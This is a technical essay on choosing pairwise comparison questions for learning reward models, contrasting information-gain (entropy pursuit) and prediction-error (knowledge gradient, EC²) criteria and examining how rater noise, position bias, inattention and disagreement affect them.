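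Pairwise comparisons can reproduce this example with only three features. If the candidate weight vectors form a ring around an axis, a plane through the origin can separate any one of them from the rest. The problem depends on a poor pool of comparisons, because a learner that could construct its own pairs would split the ring in half. The example's measure of performance is also strict, since with 1,000 candidates, a learner that asked nothing and always predicted the answer implied by most candidates would be right 99.9% of the time.

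An obvious remedy is to measure information about the class instead of the candidates, or to choose the question that most reduces the chance of naming the wrong class. Their other example defeats both. Take 1,024 classes of two candidates each, and label the candidates in each class 0 and 1. The pool contains:

- a question that reveals the label;
- ten questions, one for each binary digit of the class number, which reveal whether that digit equals the label;
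- 1,024 questions, one for each class, which reveal whether it is the right one;
- an unlimited supply of questions that reveal nothing.

A learner can identify the class in 11 questions by asking for the label and then asking the ten digit questions. But the label alone gives no information about the class, and neither does any digit question without the label. A learner that scores each question by how much information its answer alone gives about the class therefore scores all 11 at zero. It asks about the classes one by one instead, which takes about 512 questions on average. More generally, Golovin and colleagues prove that such a policy can need at least n/(4 log₂ n) times as many questions as the best one, where n is the number of candidates.

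Entropy pursuit works well here because it measures information about the individual candidates. The label and digit questions each provide a full bit in any order, so it identifies the candidate and its class in 11 questions. The example with the lone candidate was the reverse. Entropy pursuit gave no reason to ask the right question there, while a learner that used only information about the class would have asked it immediately.

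Reward models rarely have to predict the kind of target used in the second example. Each digit of the class number records whether two answers agree, like the earlier question of whether a rater's preferences on two unrelated pairs match. On a test pair, the model predicts only a single preference. The example therefore doesn't show that such failures are common for a linear reward.

### Cutting edges between classes

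Golovin and colleagues propose a score that handles both examples. They draw an edge between every two candidates in different classes, weighted by the product of the two candidates' probabilities. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two candidates. The policy, called EC² (for equivalence class edge cutting), chooses the question expected to cut the largest total weight. Since there are no edges within a class, telling apart candidates that lead to the same decision doesn't raise a question's score.

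In the example with a lone candidate, every edge leads to that candidate, so the question about it cuts them all. In the example with 1,024 classes, the label question leaves one candidate in each class, so it cuts three quarters of the total edge weight without revealing the class. Each digit question also cuts three quarters, while a question about a single class cuts about 0.3% on average. EC² therefore needs 11 questions, the same number as the best policy.

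The score is adaptive submodular, the stronger form of diminishing returns that information gain lacks. It follows that EC² needs on average at most

2 ln(1/p) + 1

times as many questions as the best policy, where p is the probability of the least likely candidate. For 2,048 equally likely candidates the factor is about 16, far more than EC² needs in this example but far less than the 46 by which the class-based policies exceed the optimum.

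To handle a noisy rater, the method treats every combination of a candidate and a pattern of errors as a separate candidate. If the learner knows that exactly one of N answers will be wrong, each original candidate becomes N copies, all in the same class. This reduces the noisy problem to an error-free one, but the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of questions. Golovin and colleagues therefore offer a fast approximation, EffECXtive, which lowers 1 − Σp², where the p are the class probabilities. For a test pair with probabilities q and 1 − q, this quantity is 2q(1 − q), which is twice q(1 − q), the curved substitute for misclassification error suggested earlier to avoid stalls.

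One test of the approximation, EffECXtive, used pairs of gambles to find out which of four economic theories best described how a person chooses between them. In 1,000 simulated runs with Bradley–Terry noise, EffECXtive identified the right theory more often than information gain did, and information gain did better than random questions. Greedily reducing the expected loss did worse than random, as did asking the question with the least predictable answer. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain was marginally better than EffECXtive. The task was to choose between theories, not to predict preferences, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to reward models. The results do suggest that a greedy error score needs some correction before a learner relies on it alone.

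### Breaking ties by error

These cases suggest a way to combine the two criteria: among nearly balanced comparisons, ask the one that most lowers the error on test pairs. One round would go like this:

1. Calculate how each available pair splits the belief.
2. Keep the pairs whose information gain is within 1% of the best. If a balanced pair is available, these are the pairs with splits between 45/55 and 55/45.
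3. For these pairs only, calculate the expected misclassification error after the answer.
4. Ask about the pair with the lowest error. If several are equal, choose the one that most lowers the average of q(1 − q) over the test pairs.

With the symmetric belief, this rule selects the question about accuracy first. With two known signs, it selects either the question about politeness or the one about accuracy against brevity, depending on the tests. In the example with a lone candidate, it selects the decisive question immediately. The bisection policy is a precedent for this rule, with squared error in place of misclassification error.

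The rule gives up very little information. If a nearly balanced pair is always available, ten questions at a 15% error rate reduce the entropy by at least 3.87 bits on average, compared with a maximum of 3.90. The rule also needs less computation than the full knowledge gradient. With 15 options there are 105 pairs, and if ten pass the filter, the learner evaluates only those ten against all the test pairs, which takes about 1,050 evaluations instead of 11,025.

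If the developer can't specify the test pairs, step 4 can reasonably use the distance D between the average weight vectors on the two sides instead. Choosing by D favours compact beliefs, which works well when test pairs differ in random directions, but it would lead to the wrong question if every test pair required a choice between accuracy and brevity.

The 1% limit can exclude a useful question. In the example where the learner was 70% sure about accuracy, the rule would select the brevity question and leave an error of 0.285 instead of 0.185. To allow the accuracy question, the developer would have to accept a 15% loss of information on that answer. A developer with many questions left may prefer to keep the limit tight, since the accuracy question can be asked later, but has no reason to keep the limit when only one question is left.

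## Simulations of the two policies for a linear reward

The examples so far exaggerate the conflict between the two criteria, because each has only a few options and uses tests chosen to make the criteria disagree. Pallone and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with simulated users and a large collection of real items. Each policy did better on its own measure, but the differences were small in every setting. They concluded that entropy pursuit is the better choice in practice because it takes far less computation. However, their simulations leave out most of the conditions that cause the criteria to diverge, and there appears to be no published replication.

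### The set-up

The options were the 13,108 condensed-matter physics papers from 2014 mentioned earlier. Pallone and colleagues used a topic model, latent Dirichlet allocation, to turn each paper into a short list of numbers describing its mix of topics. They chose it partly because a short list makes sampling from the belief faster.

They used a normal distribution as the initial belief and fitted its mean and covariance to the features of a sample of papers, so the learner expected a user's weights to resemble the topics of a typical paper. They justify this because people who read physics papers also write them, but acknowledge that it would not be reasonable for most other items.

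Scoring every pair in the collection was impractical, so each policy chose from a random subsample of 15 papers. Both policies used weight vectors drawn by the hit-and-run sampler. The simulated user then answered with constant-error noise, and the learner updated its belief. In the main setting, the user picked at random on 30% of questions, which gives the 15% error rate used above for pairs. Other settings had more noise or a more informative initial belief. Questions offered two or three papers, but every test used a pair. All results are averages over 100 simulated runs.

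### Small differences

Entropy pursuit lowered entropy slightly faster, and the knowledge gradient lowered misclassification error slightly faster. Pallone and colleagues were surprised by how similarly the two policies performed on both measures. The similarity held at each noise level and for each initial belief.

The averages are accurate to ±0.007 in misclassification error and ±0.06 bits in entropy. If the two policies' runs were independent, the differences between them are accurate to about ±0.010 and ±0.085 bits. For comparison, 0.085 bits is about a fifth of the information gained from one balanced comparison at a 15% error rate. The simulations can therefore rule out a large advantage for either policy in these settings, but not a small one.

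The results also suggest that the knowledge gradient's stalls did little harm here, probably because the test pairs were so varied.

Pallone and colleagues recommend entropy pursuit because it performs about as well and takes much less computation. They add that it would very likely perform better if both policies had the same amount of computation, since it could then search 149 papers instead of 15. They did not test this, and it is doubtful because the 105 pairs among 15 papers are already likely to include one that is almost perfectly balanced. Searching more papers would help only if nearly all of those pairs were lopsided.

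### Two options or three

The measures differed more clearly on how many papers to show at once than on which pair to ask about. Entropy always fell faster with three papers than with two. Misclassification error fell faster with two when the answers were very noisy or the initial belief was informative, and faster with three only when noise was low and the initial belief was uninformative.

A small calculation shows how it can arise. Suppose all six rankings of papers A, B and C are equally likely, and the user answers 30% of questions at random, regardless of their size.

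| Question | Gain (bits) | Error on A or B | Error on A or C | Error on B or C | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.390 | 0.150 | 0.383 | 0.383 | 0.306 |
| A, B and C together | 0.663 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.267 |

The larger question provides 70% more information than the pair but lowers the average error by only 20% more. If the user picks A or B, the answer shifts the odds between those two papers by a factor of 5.7, the same as in a pair. But a third of the time the user picks C, which gives no information about A against B. If more than half of the tests are between A and B, the pair is the better question.

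An informative belief has a similar effect. The learner is already fairly sure about most test pairs, so only a few guesses could still change, and the learner can use a two-option question to target one of them directly. More noise shrinks both reductions in error by the same proportion, so it does not reverse the order in this example. But it also makes a confident guess harder to overturn, so it could favour pairs once the learner has a strong belief.

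Pallone and colleagues interpret the result differently. They suggest that real people may answer less reliably when they have more options, and in the extreme may suffer "decision paralysis", and they say that the knowledge gradient captures this intuition. But their simulated users picked at random equally often whether they saw two papers or three, so paralysis cannot explain the simulated result.

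This noise model overstates the benefit of larger questions. Suppose the learner adds a third paper that the user would never deliberately choose. The user now picks the better of the original two 80% of the time, the worse one 10% of the time, and the added one 10% of the time. When the user picks the added paper, the learner can tell that the pick was random, which it could not do with a pair. Adding the paper therefore raises the information gain from 0.390 to 0.447 bits, but a real person would rarely make such an obvious mistake.

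This makes one of their findings puzzling: both policies failed to learn anything about the user's preferences when noise was high and each question had three options. If users picked at random half the time, a balanced three-option question would still gain 0.33 bits, compared with 0.19 for a pair. Their only explanation is that both policies were too "aggressive". The cause could be the small menu, the greedy choices or inaccurate sampling, and the simulations do not show which. Even so, they give sound practical advice, which is to use pairs by default and not let entropy pursuit decide how many options to show.

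### What the simulations could have missed

The small menu limits both policies, but it probably limits the knowledge gradient more. If only about ten of the 105 pairs are nearly balanced, the knowledge gradient has few chances to find one that is both informative and unusually useful for the tests. A larger menu would offer more such pairs, but entropy pursuit would gain little from them. The knowledge gradient must also estimate a separate quantity for every combination of question and test. Errors in those estimates could make it choose the wrong pair, which would make its advantage look smaller.

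Entropy pursuit was also protected because the questions and tests came from the same collection of pairs. It does not use the tests to choose questions, but any pair it could choose could also have appeared as a test. It therefore could not use ten questions on a feature that no test involved, as the learner in the rectangle example could.

The initial belief strengthens this protection because its covariance also came from the papers. If one of two uncorrelated topics has twice the variance of the other across papers, the learner's initial variance for the weight on that topic is also twice as large. The topic therefore contributes four times as much to the variance of the reward gap, in both questions and tests. This means the learner is most uncertain about the weights that matter most for its predictions. If the initial belief came from another source, reducing uncertainty and reducing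 error could require quite different questions.

The constant error rate removes another possible source of disagreement between the policies. It meant that answers were no less reliable when entropy pursuit chose papers with almost equal rewards. If errors depended on the pair, both policies would also have to account for how reliable each answer was likely to be. They might do this differently, but these simulations don't test that.

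Finally, all the answers came from simulated users with exactly linear preferences, and the learner knew their error rate. When the model is wrong, a learner can become more certain of its weights while its predictions stay poor, because no weight vector describes the person well. The knowledge gradient can also go wrong, since it calculates the expected error from the same faulty belief. The two policies could fail in different ways, which simulations with a correct model cannot show. Pallone and colleagues call for tests on recorded answers from real users.

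### Evidence from market research

Market researchers have spent decades comparing ways to choose questions. In choice-based conjoint analysis, people choose between products described by a few attributes, and the researcher estimates the weight of each attribute. The model is usually a linear reward with logit noise, which for pairs is the same as Bradley–Terry noise. None of the studies below compares entropy pursuit with a policy that minimizes misclassification error, but some compare similar policies.

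*Optimal Designs for the Measurement of Consumer Preferences* (Kessels, 2006) is the nearest parallel. It compares four criteria for designing a fixed questionnaire that everyone answers in full. Two are meant to make the estimated weights precise. D-optimality minimizes the determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, and A-optimality minimizes the sum of their variances. D-optimality is closely related to information gain because the entropy of a normal distribution rises with the logarithm of its covariance determinant. The other two criteria are meant to make predictions of people's choices precise. V-optimality minimizes the average variance of the predicted choice probabilities, and G-optimality minimizes the largest such variance.

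The products had three attributes, which gave 18 possible products and five weights to estimate. Kessels built questionnaires of 12 pairs or 8 triples, so each showed 24 products in total. For each of 50 true weight vectors, 50 simulated respondents answered each questionnaire, and Kessels repeated this 1,000 times. The table shows how often each criterion gave the most accurate predictions and how long one attempt at building a questionnaire took.

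| Criterion | Best predictions, pairs | Best predictions, triples | Time, pairs | Time, triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (weights) | 18% | 14% | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| A (weights) | 6% | 10% | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| G (worst prediction) | 16% | 22% | 2.5 hours | 11 hours |
| V (average prediction) | 60% | 54% | 2.5 hours | 11 hours |

V-optimality most often performed best, but by small margins. For pairs, the D-optimal questionnaire was 97% as efficient as the V-optimal one at prediction, so it would need about 3% more respondents to predict as well. The V-optimal questionnaire was 93% as efficient as the D-optimal one by the D criterion. Kessels recommended D-optimality because the small improvement in prediction did not justify the extra computation V-optimality required.

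This agrees with Pallone and colleagues, under a noise model in which errors do depend on the pair. But the questionnaires weren't adaptive, and V-optimality differs from minimizing misclassification error because it rewards a more precise probability even when the best guess stays the same. It therefore should not stall as the knowledge gradient can. Like Pallone and colleagues, Kessels tested predictions on the same set of products that supplied the questions.

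Computing time later became a weaker argument against the prediction-based criteria. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Constructing Bayesian Optimal Choice Designs*, Kessels, Jones and colleagues (2009) presented a much faster algorithm for all four criteria. They said earlier algorithms for the prediction-based criteria had been too slow for commercial use.

Kessels also found that triples gave better predictions than pairs, which seems to contradict the results of Pallone and colleagues for noisy answers. But Kessels tested the triples on choices among three products and the pairs on choices between two. With three products, the probabilities are smaller on average, which tends to make their errors smaller too. Triples also gave slightly more accurate weights, which is a fairer comparison.

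Yu, Goos and Vandebroek (2012) tested information gain itself in *A comparison of different Bayesian design criteria*. They compared questionnaires based on four measures: the Fisher information matrix (which D-optimality normally uses), a generalized version of it, the expected covariance of the weights after the answers, and the expected information gain. The generalized matrix and the expected covariance did best in their simulations, and they recommended the generalized matrix because it was easier to compute. This is modest evidence against information gain as a criterion for questionnaires. But we can infer little from it about how entropy pursuit would compare with the knowledge gradient, because none of the four measures was the error on later pairs.

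Sauré and Vielma tested adaptive questions in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*. Their policy chose each pair to minimize the expected D-error, which is based on the same determinant as D-optimality. They compared it with three geometric methods on simulated people with 12 weights each. When people varied widely and answered noisily, the policy reduced the D-error to 0.41 after 16 questions, compared with 0.59 to 0.67 for the other methods. They then re-estimated everyone's weights with the same Bayesian model. The weights estimated from the policy's questions mispredicted 18% of later choices, compared with 23% to 25% for the other methods.

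Greater certainty about the weights therefore went with better predictions, even though the policy did not use the test questions. Part of the reason may be how it chooses among balanced pairs. Sauré and Vielma show that, for a normal belief and logit noise, the score depends only on a pair's expected reward gap and the learner's uncertainty about that gap. Among pairs with an expected gap of zero, the policy picks the one with the most uncertain gap. This cuts the belief across its longest axis and leaves it more compact. Entropy pursuit under constant-error noise does not favor pairs with more uncertain gaps.

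An earlier paper, *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007), applies the same two principles directly. Its method looks for questions that are nearly balanced and that cut the belief across its longest axis. The learner assumed constant-error noise while the simulated people answered with logit noise, but the method still estimated the weights more accurately than random questions did.

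The study also included 1,728 wine consumers, who answered ten adaptive questions and ten fixed ones that a pretest had helped to design, then ranked six cases of wine. In Australia and New Zealand, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.483 with adaptive questions and 0.449 with fixed ones. In the United States the figures were 0.300 and 0.293, and in the smaller of the two American panels the fixed questions did slightly better. Two adaptive policies would probably differ by less than adaptive and fixed questions did, so a test of entropy pursuit against the knowledge gradient on real raters might need thousands of people to show which is better.

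## How the model of human error changes the choice

Under Bradley–Terry noise, the learner has to consider how reliably the rater can answer as well as how evenly a pair splits the learner's belief. This noise model also makes the two criteria differ in a new way, because answers now provide information about the size of the weights, which reduces entropy but not misclassification error.

### How often raters contradict themselves

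*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measured how often people repeat their choices. Ten people compared chatbot answers to their own past questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 34 of 46 cases (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better".

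If each answer is wrong independently with probability e, the two answers agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement of 74% then implies an error rate of about 15%, and 59% implies about 29%. The samples are so small that the difference could be due to chance. The calculation also overstates the errors of people who changed their minds, and misses mistakes that people made twice.

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts who compared research reports from six AI systems also agreed less when the systems were close in quality. They agreed substantially more on three systems that clearly differed in quality.

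*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* drops slight preferences and keeps 291 clear ones. This makes the data more reliable, but it also removes the close calls from the test, so the model's 72.8% accuracy applies only to clear preferences.

### Balance no longer fixes the gain

Suppose the weight on one feature is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the two options differ only in that feature. Every such pair is balanced, so under constant-error noise comparing any of them would yield 0.390 bits, but under Bradley–Terry noise the gain depends on how much the options differ.

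| Difference in the feature | Rater's error rate | Information gain (bits) | Learner's error on the weight's sign afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 0.007 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.160 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.473 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.725 | 0.05 |

The gain from the widest pair is about 100 times the gain from the narrowest. For small differences, the gain is proportional to the square of the difference.

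Here, both criteria select the pair whose features differ most. With a linear reward, doubling the feature difference doubles the reward gap between the options for every set of weights, without moving the plane that separates weights favoring one option from weights favoring the other. A learner that can construct pairs should therefore make the options differ as much as possible while they remain realistic and the reward remains linear.

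The two criteria lead to different choices when one pair would get a more reliable answer and the other a more uncertain one. Suppose the weights on accuracy and brevity are each +1 or −1. The learner is 80% sure that the accuracy weight is positive and considers either sign equally likely for brevity. It can ask about a pair that differs by 3 in accuracy or a pair that differs by 2 in brevity. Half of the tests involve only accuracy, and the other half involve only brevity.

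| Question | Information gain (bits) | Misclassification error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.350 |
| Accuracy, differing by 3 | 0.500 | 0.274 |
| Brevity, differing by 2 | 0.473 | 0.160 |

Entropy pursuit selects the accuracy pair because the rater will answer that comparison more reliably, while the knowledge gradient selects the brevity pair. If the rater were equally likely to err on every pair, both methods would select the balanced brevity pair, so the disagreement comes entirely from the error model.

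Bradley–Terry noise also makes the knowledge gradient stall less often when the gaps within pairs are large and more often when the pairs are near-ties. An answer about the pair that differs by 3 can shift the odds on the weight's sign by a factor of 20, enough to overturn the learner's guess even if it is up to 95% sure. For the pair that differs by 0.2, the factor is only 1.2, so the question's knowledge gradient is zero once the learner is more than 55% sure.

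### Volume removal and identical options

A learner that ignores the rater's difficulty can end up asking absurd questions. Bıyık and colleagues showed this for maximum volume removal, then a popular method in robotics. When the learner updates its belief after an answer, the probabilities sum to less than one before rescaling, and the missing part is the volume removed. If the learner expects the first option with probability p, the expected volume removed is

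p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The score reaches its maximum of 0.5 when p is one half. Under constant-error noise, it ranks pairs in the same order as information gain, because both scores rise as p approaches one half. Under Bradley–Terry noise, it gives all four pairs in the first table the maximum score.

It also gives the maximum value to two identical options, because the rater then picks each half the time whatever the weights are. Bıyık and colleagues state this as Theorem 1. Their printed proof squares the answer probabilities before averaging them over the weights instead of after, but the result still holds. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because optimizers got stuck at other, more informative pairs before reaching this solution.

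In their example, a robot is learning how fast the user wants it to reach for a plate, and it considers every speed from 0 to 10 m/s equally likely. Volume removal may lead it to ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 m/s. The question splits the possibilities in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

Suppose the reward falls with the square of the distance from the user's preferred speed, so that it is linear in the features speed and speed squared. The wide question, which compares 2 with 8 m/s, splits the robot's belief at 5 m/s, as the narrow one does. A user who prefers 6 m/s answers the narrow question correctly 60% of the time and the wide one almost always. Averaged over all preferred speeds, the robot gains 0.19 bits from the narrow question and 0.96 bits from the wide one.

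Information gain subtracts the rater's uncertainty, so it gives identical options a score of zero and favours questions that the rater can answer easily but whose answers the learner cannot predict. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) proves that identical options also get the lowest possible score under probit noise, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution.

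### Information gain against volume removal

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two scores on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches around obstacles. Each task had four to six features. For each task, they drew 100 true weight vectors of length one and simulated raters with Bradley–Terry noise. They used each score to choose from the same 500,000 random pairs.

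Information gain led to faster learning on all four tasks, and the simulated raters made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. The measure of learning was the average cosine between the true weight vector and samples from the belief. A cosine ignores length, so it doesn't measure how well the size of the weights was learned.

A second version let raters answer "about equal". Under the model's settings, a rater gives this answer 46% of the time when the rewards are equal and 10% of the time when they differ by 3. With this option, identical options no longer maximize volume removal. That method improved considerably, but information gain still did better. The "about equal" answers also directly helped learning on three of the four tasks, because they show that the gap in reward is small. But people vary widely in how often they use such an option. In *Preferences Order, Ratings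 Anchor*, annotators' tie rates ranged from zero to 25.7%.

The user study had 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in a random order, without knowing which method produced which question. People rated the questions chosen for information gain as easier on all three tasks. In the two simulations, they also reported fewer pairs they could not tell apart.

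Afterwards, participants in the simulations watched two trajectories, each optimized for the reward that one method had learned. On both tasks, they preferred the trajectory from information gain. The comparison excluded the real robot because optimizing its trajectories took too long.

These results are good evidence for modelling how hard each comparison is for the rater, but not for choosing entropy over prediction error. A knowledge-gradient policy with the same noise model would also avoid comparing identical options, because the rater's answer cannot change any guess.

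There is some direct evidence that choosing questions for information gain improves predictions of real people's answers. In the 2020 study, ten people taught a robot a kind of mini-golf. After 15 questions chosen for information gain, the learned reward predicted 74% of their answers on separate random pairs, compared with 62% after 15 random questions. In the simulations, the advantage depended on the test pairs. Most random trajectories were dull, and the researchers warn that a test set full of them could make random questions look as good as those chosen for information gain, or better, so they selected a diverse set.

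### Learning the size of the weights

Under the Bradley–Terry model, answers provide information about how consistent a rater is, which the model represents as the length of the weight vector. Suppose there is one feature, whose weight is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. When two options differ by one unit, the rater picks the better one 62% of the time if the weight is 0.5 and 95% of the time if it is 3. The answer provides 0.13 bits of information on average, but it doesn't change the prediction of which option the rater prefers, because the rater prefers more of the feature at either weight.

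Entropy pursuit may therefore choose this question over a more useful one. If a second weight is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the available pair differs by 0.8 in that feature, the question about its sign gains only 0.11 bits. Yet it would lower the error on tests of that feature from 0.50 to 0.31, while the question about size would not lower any error.

With several features, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change the predictions, but changing a single weight can when features compete. Suppose the brevity weight is known to be 1 and the accuracy weight is either 0.5 or 3. The accuracy weight then determines the result of every test that trades one point of accuracy against one point of brevity. In this case, asking the same question about accuracy lowers the error on those tests from 0.50 to 0.34.

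Questions about the size of the gap between two options become attractive mainly late in learning. While the learner has no idea which option is better, an answer reveals almost nothing about how large the gap is. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) measured this in 31,854 judgments by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. One choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. Once the learner can predict the answer, a surprising choice is evidence that the rater is inconsistent.

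Over a long series, the share of questions about the weight vector's length depends on the number of features, d. The vector has one length and d − 1 angles that fix its direction. Suppose each question informs the learner about only one of these. If the belief is roughly normal, the variance of an estimate after n answers is proportional to 1/n, so the next answer gains about ½ log₂((n + 1)/n) bits whatever the error rate. Entropy pursuit then keeps asking about the quantity with the fewest answers, so about one question in d is about length. With three features that is a third, and with 100 it is 1%. This is only a rough guide, because real comparisons usually inform the learner about several quantities at once.

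These questions are not entirely wasted, even for prediction. A learner that knows how consistent the rater is also knows how far to trust later answers. The knowledge gradient gives no credit for this because it looks only one answer ahead. But a learner that wants only predictions can replace the information about the weights with the information about their direction:

I(direction; answer) = H(answer) − H(answer | direction).

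This is zero in the example with weights of 0.5 and 3.

The size of a reward gap matters directly when training balances the reward against something else. RLHF usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original language model. If the penalty has a coefficient of 1, the ideal trained model multiplies the original model's odds between two answers by exp(gap). A gap of 0.5 raises the odds of the better answer by a factor of 1.6, and a gap of 3 by a factor of 20. Developers can correct a wrong overall scale by tuning the coefficient, so size matters most when they cannot tune it freely or when they add the learned reward to another score with fixed units.

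Even then, the learner may confuse how strong a rater's preferences are with how carefully the rater chooses. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues add a "temperature" to the model, a number that multiplies every reward and sets how noisy the choices are. Only the product of the temperature and the weights affects the answers, so a careful rater with mild preferences looks the same as a careless rater with strong ones.

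### A wrong error rate

All these calculations assume that the learner's error model is right. It would be wrong if, for example, the rater's error rate were the same for every pair but rose from 15% to 30% as the rater got tired, while the learner still assumed 15%.

If the learner assumes too low an error rate, entropy pursuit still chooses the same pairs, because a balanced pair is best at every error rate below one half. But the learner becomes overconfident. It calculates that ten balanced answers provide 3.9 bits of information, when at the true error rate they can provide at most 1.2 bits.

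The knowledge gradient can also lead the learner to ask the wrong question. In the earlier example, 90% of the tests concern accuracy and 10% brevity, and the learner is 80% sure about accuracy and undecided about brevity. Using the knowledge gradient, the learner asks about accuracy because it expects this to lower the error from 0.23 to 0.185. A contrary answer then changes the learner's mind, although a human error rate of 30% is too high to justify the change. The error rises to 0.32, whereas asking about brevity would have lowered it to 0.21.

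Assuming a constant error rate when the rater actually makes more errors on near-ties is riskier for both policies. After one answer about the pair that differs by 0.2, the learner assigns 85% probability to the weight's sign when it should assign 55%. As learning proceeds, more of the balanced pairs are near-ties, so entropy pursuit runs into this problem more often. A developer can detect it by repeating some close comparisons and checking whether the answers agree.

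### Position bias

Some raters favour whichever option comes first. If the learner shuffles the order, the bias doesn't systematically help either option, but it makes the rater look less consistent. Suppose the true gap between two options is 2 and coming first adds 1 to an option's exponent. With a random order, the rater picks the better option 84% of the time instead of 88%, as if the gap were 1.67. This mostly distorts the estimated size of the weights, which affects the learning target of entropy pursuit more than the predictions targeted by the knowledge gradient.

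A fixed order does more harm. If the longer answer always comes first, a rater with no preference about length picks it 73% of the time, and the learner concludes that the rater likes long answers. Xing shows that a Bradley–Terry reward can fit this kind of bias perfectly, so a good fit to the answers does not reveal it. Both criteria then reward the learner for becoming certain of a preference the rater does not have.

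Measured position bias varies. In *PlaylistEval* (2026), three people judged each of 152 pairs, with the intended answer in a random position. The majority chose the intended answer on 147 pairs. The people favoured neither position, but AI judges had a position preference. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, option A's share of wins ranged from 52.8% to 70.0% across annotators. Position bias may explain part of this, unless A was usually the better option.

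### Inattention

A rater may also split evenly between two options because the important difference is hard to see. One answer might contain a subtle factual error that takes ten minutes to check. Xing models this by multiplying the reward gap by an attention factor:

log-odds of picking A = default + attention × gap.

The default covers position bias and similar habits. Attention can differ from pair to pair, and a learner can infer only the product of attention and gap from the answers alone. It therefore cannot distinguish a large difference that went mostly unnoticed from a small one.

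A learner needs many more answers when attention is low. To identify the better of two options with at most a 5% chance of error, when the gap between them is 1, it needs at least 4 answers at full attention and at least 325 at a tenth of that attention. If attention is equally low on every pair, the weights appear smaller than they are, but the preferences they imply stay the same.

When raters attend more closely to some pairs than others, the learned reward can rank options in the wrong order. Xing gives an example in which A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. Suppose raters pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% and B over C 88%. The majority is right on every pair, but if the learner queries the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward puts B above A, because B beats C by a much wider margin than A does.

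A learner that assumed constant errors would get this ranking right, because it uses only which option wins more often. The more realistic noise model does worse here because it also uses the margins.

The fitted reward also depends on which questions the learner asks. In Xing's approximation for weak preferences, it puts A above B if the learner asks about that pair more than twice as often as about each of the others. This somewhat protects a policy that concentrates on the pairs it will have to predict, as the knowledge gradient tends to do. Entropy pursuit has no such tendency, and because it favours questions with reliable answers, it may ask more about B against C.

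Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous answers. No single set of scores could explain the win rates within sampling error, but the best set lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Possible causes of this small mismatch include uneven attention and the pooling of different users and questions.

Response times could help separate small gaps from hidden ones. In the study with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, hundreds of times more than the choice itself. It is unclear how well this would work for written answers, where reading takes most of the time.

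### Directing the rater's attention

A learner can try to reduce inattention instead of modelling it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, study a robot that first watches a person demonstrate a task. It works out from the demonstrations which features the person handled carelessly, such as how close a coffee cup came to someone. It replaces its belief about those features' weights with a flat one, then chooses comparisons by information gain. It can also tell the person which features to focus on.

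In simulation, performance after five questions was on average 13% better with the revised belief than with a belief taken directly from the demonstrations. In a study with 12 people, the revised belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward after ten questions, and using both helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants also found the questions easier to answer with an explanation.

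The explanations had a drawback over longer series of simulated questions. When only one feature needed attention, performance peaked early and then declined. The simulated raters ignored every other feature, so their answers gave no direct information about how to trade features off. One participant in the study had the same difficulty and was unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

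Information gain can miss this problem because the answers still reduce uncertainty about the named weights. A knowledge-gradient policy would choose other questions if enough of its test pairs involved trade-offs and its model of the rater's attention was right. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the rater's attention as the learner resolves the neglected features, but leave this to future work.

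### Disagreement between raters

Most preference data comes from many people, and some apparent errors are disagreements between them. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher for law and science than for art and daily life.

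Experts who shared the same preferences and each erred 17% of the time would produce this level of agreement, as would experts who never erred but had different preferences. The answers look alike in both cases, but collecting more of them can correct for mistakes and not for differences in preference.

Suppose 70% of raters have a weight of +1 on brevity and 30% have a weight of −1. If the learner treats them as one person and asks about pairs that differ by 1 in brevity, it estimates a weight of 0.37. If it asks about pairs that differ by 3, it estimates 0.25. The size of the estimate depends on which questions the learner chose, so any questions entropy pursuit uses to measure it are largely wasted. The sign is right in both cases, so the learner still predicts the majority's preference correctly.

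Information gain and prediction error both fail as criteria if the goal is to predict individual raters. With enough answers, the learner becomes almost certain that people prefer brevity and calculates an error close to zero, but its actual error on a randomly chosen rater is 30%.

Rankings of whole systems can hide such disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared crowd workers with experts on 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. The groups disagreed substantially on individual pairs but ranked the six models identically. A reward model has to score individual answers, so the matching rankings offer little reassurance.

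If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can keep a separate belief for each rater or group. Without that information, the learner may need more than pairwise comparisons. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) cites a theoretical result that pairwise comparisons cannot always separate a mixture of different reward functions, and asks people to rank several options at once instead.

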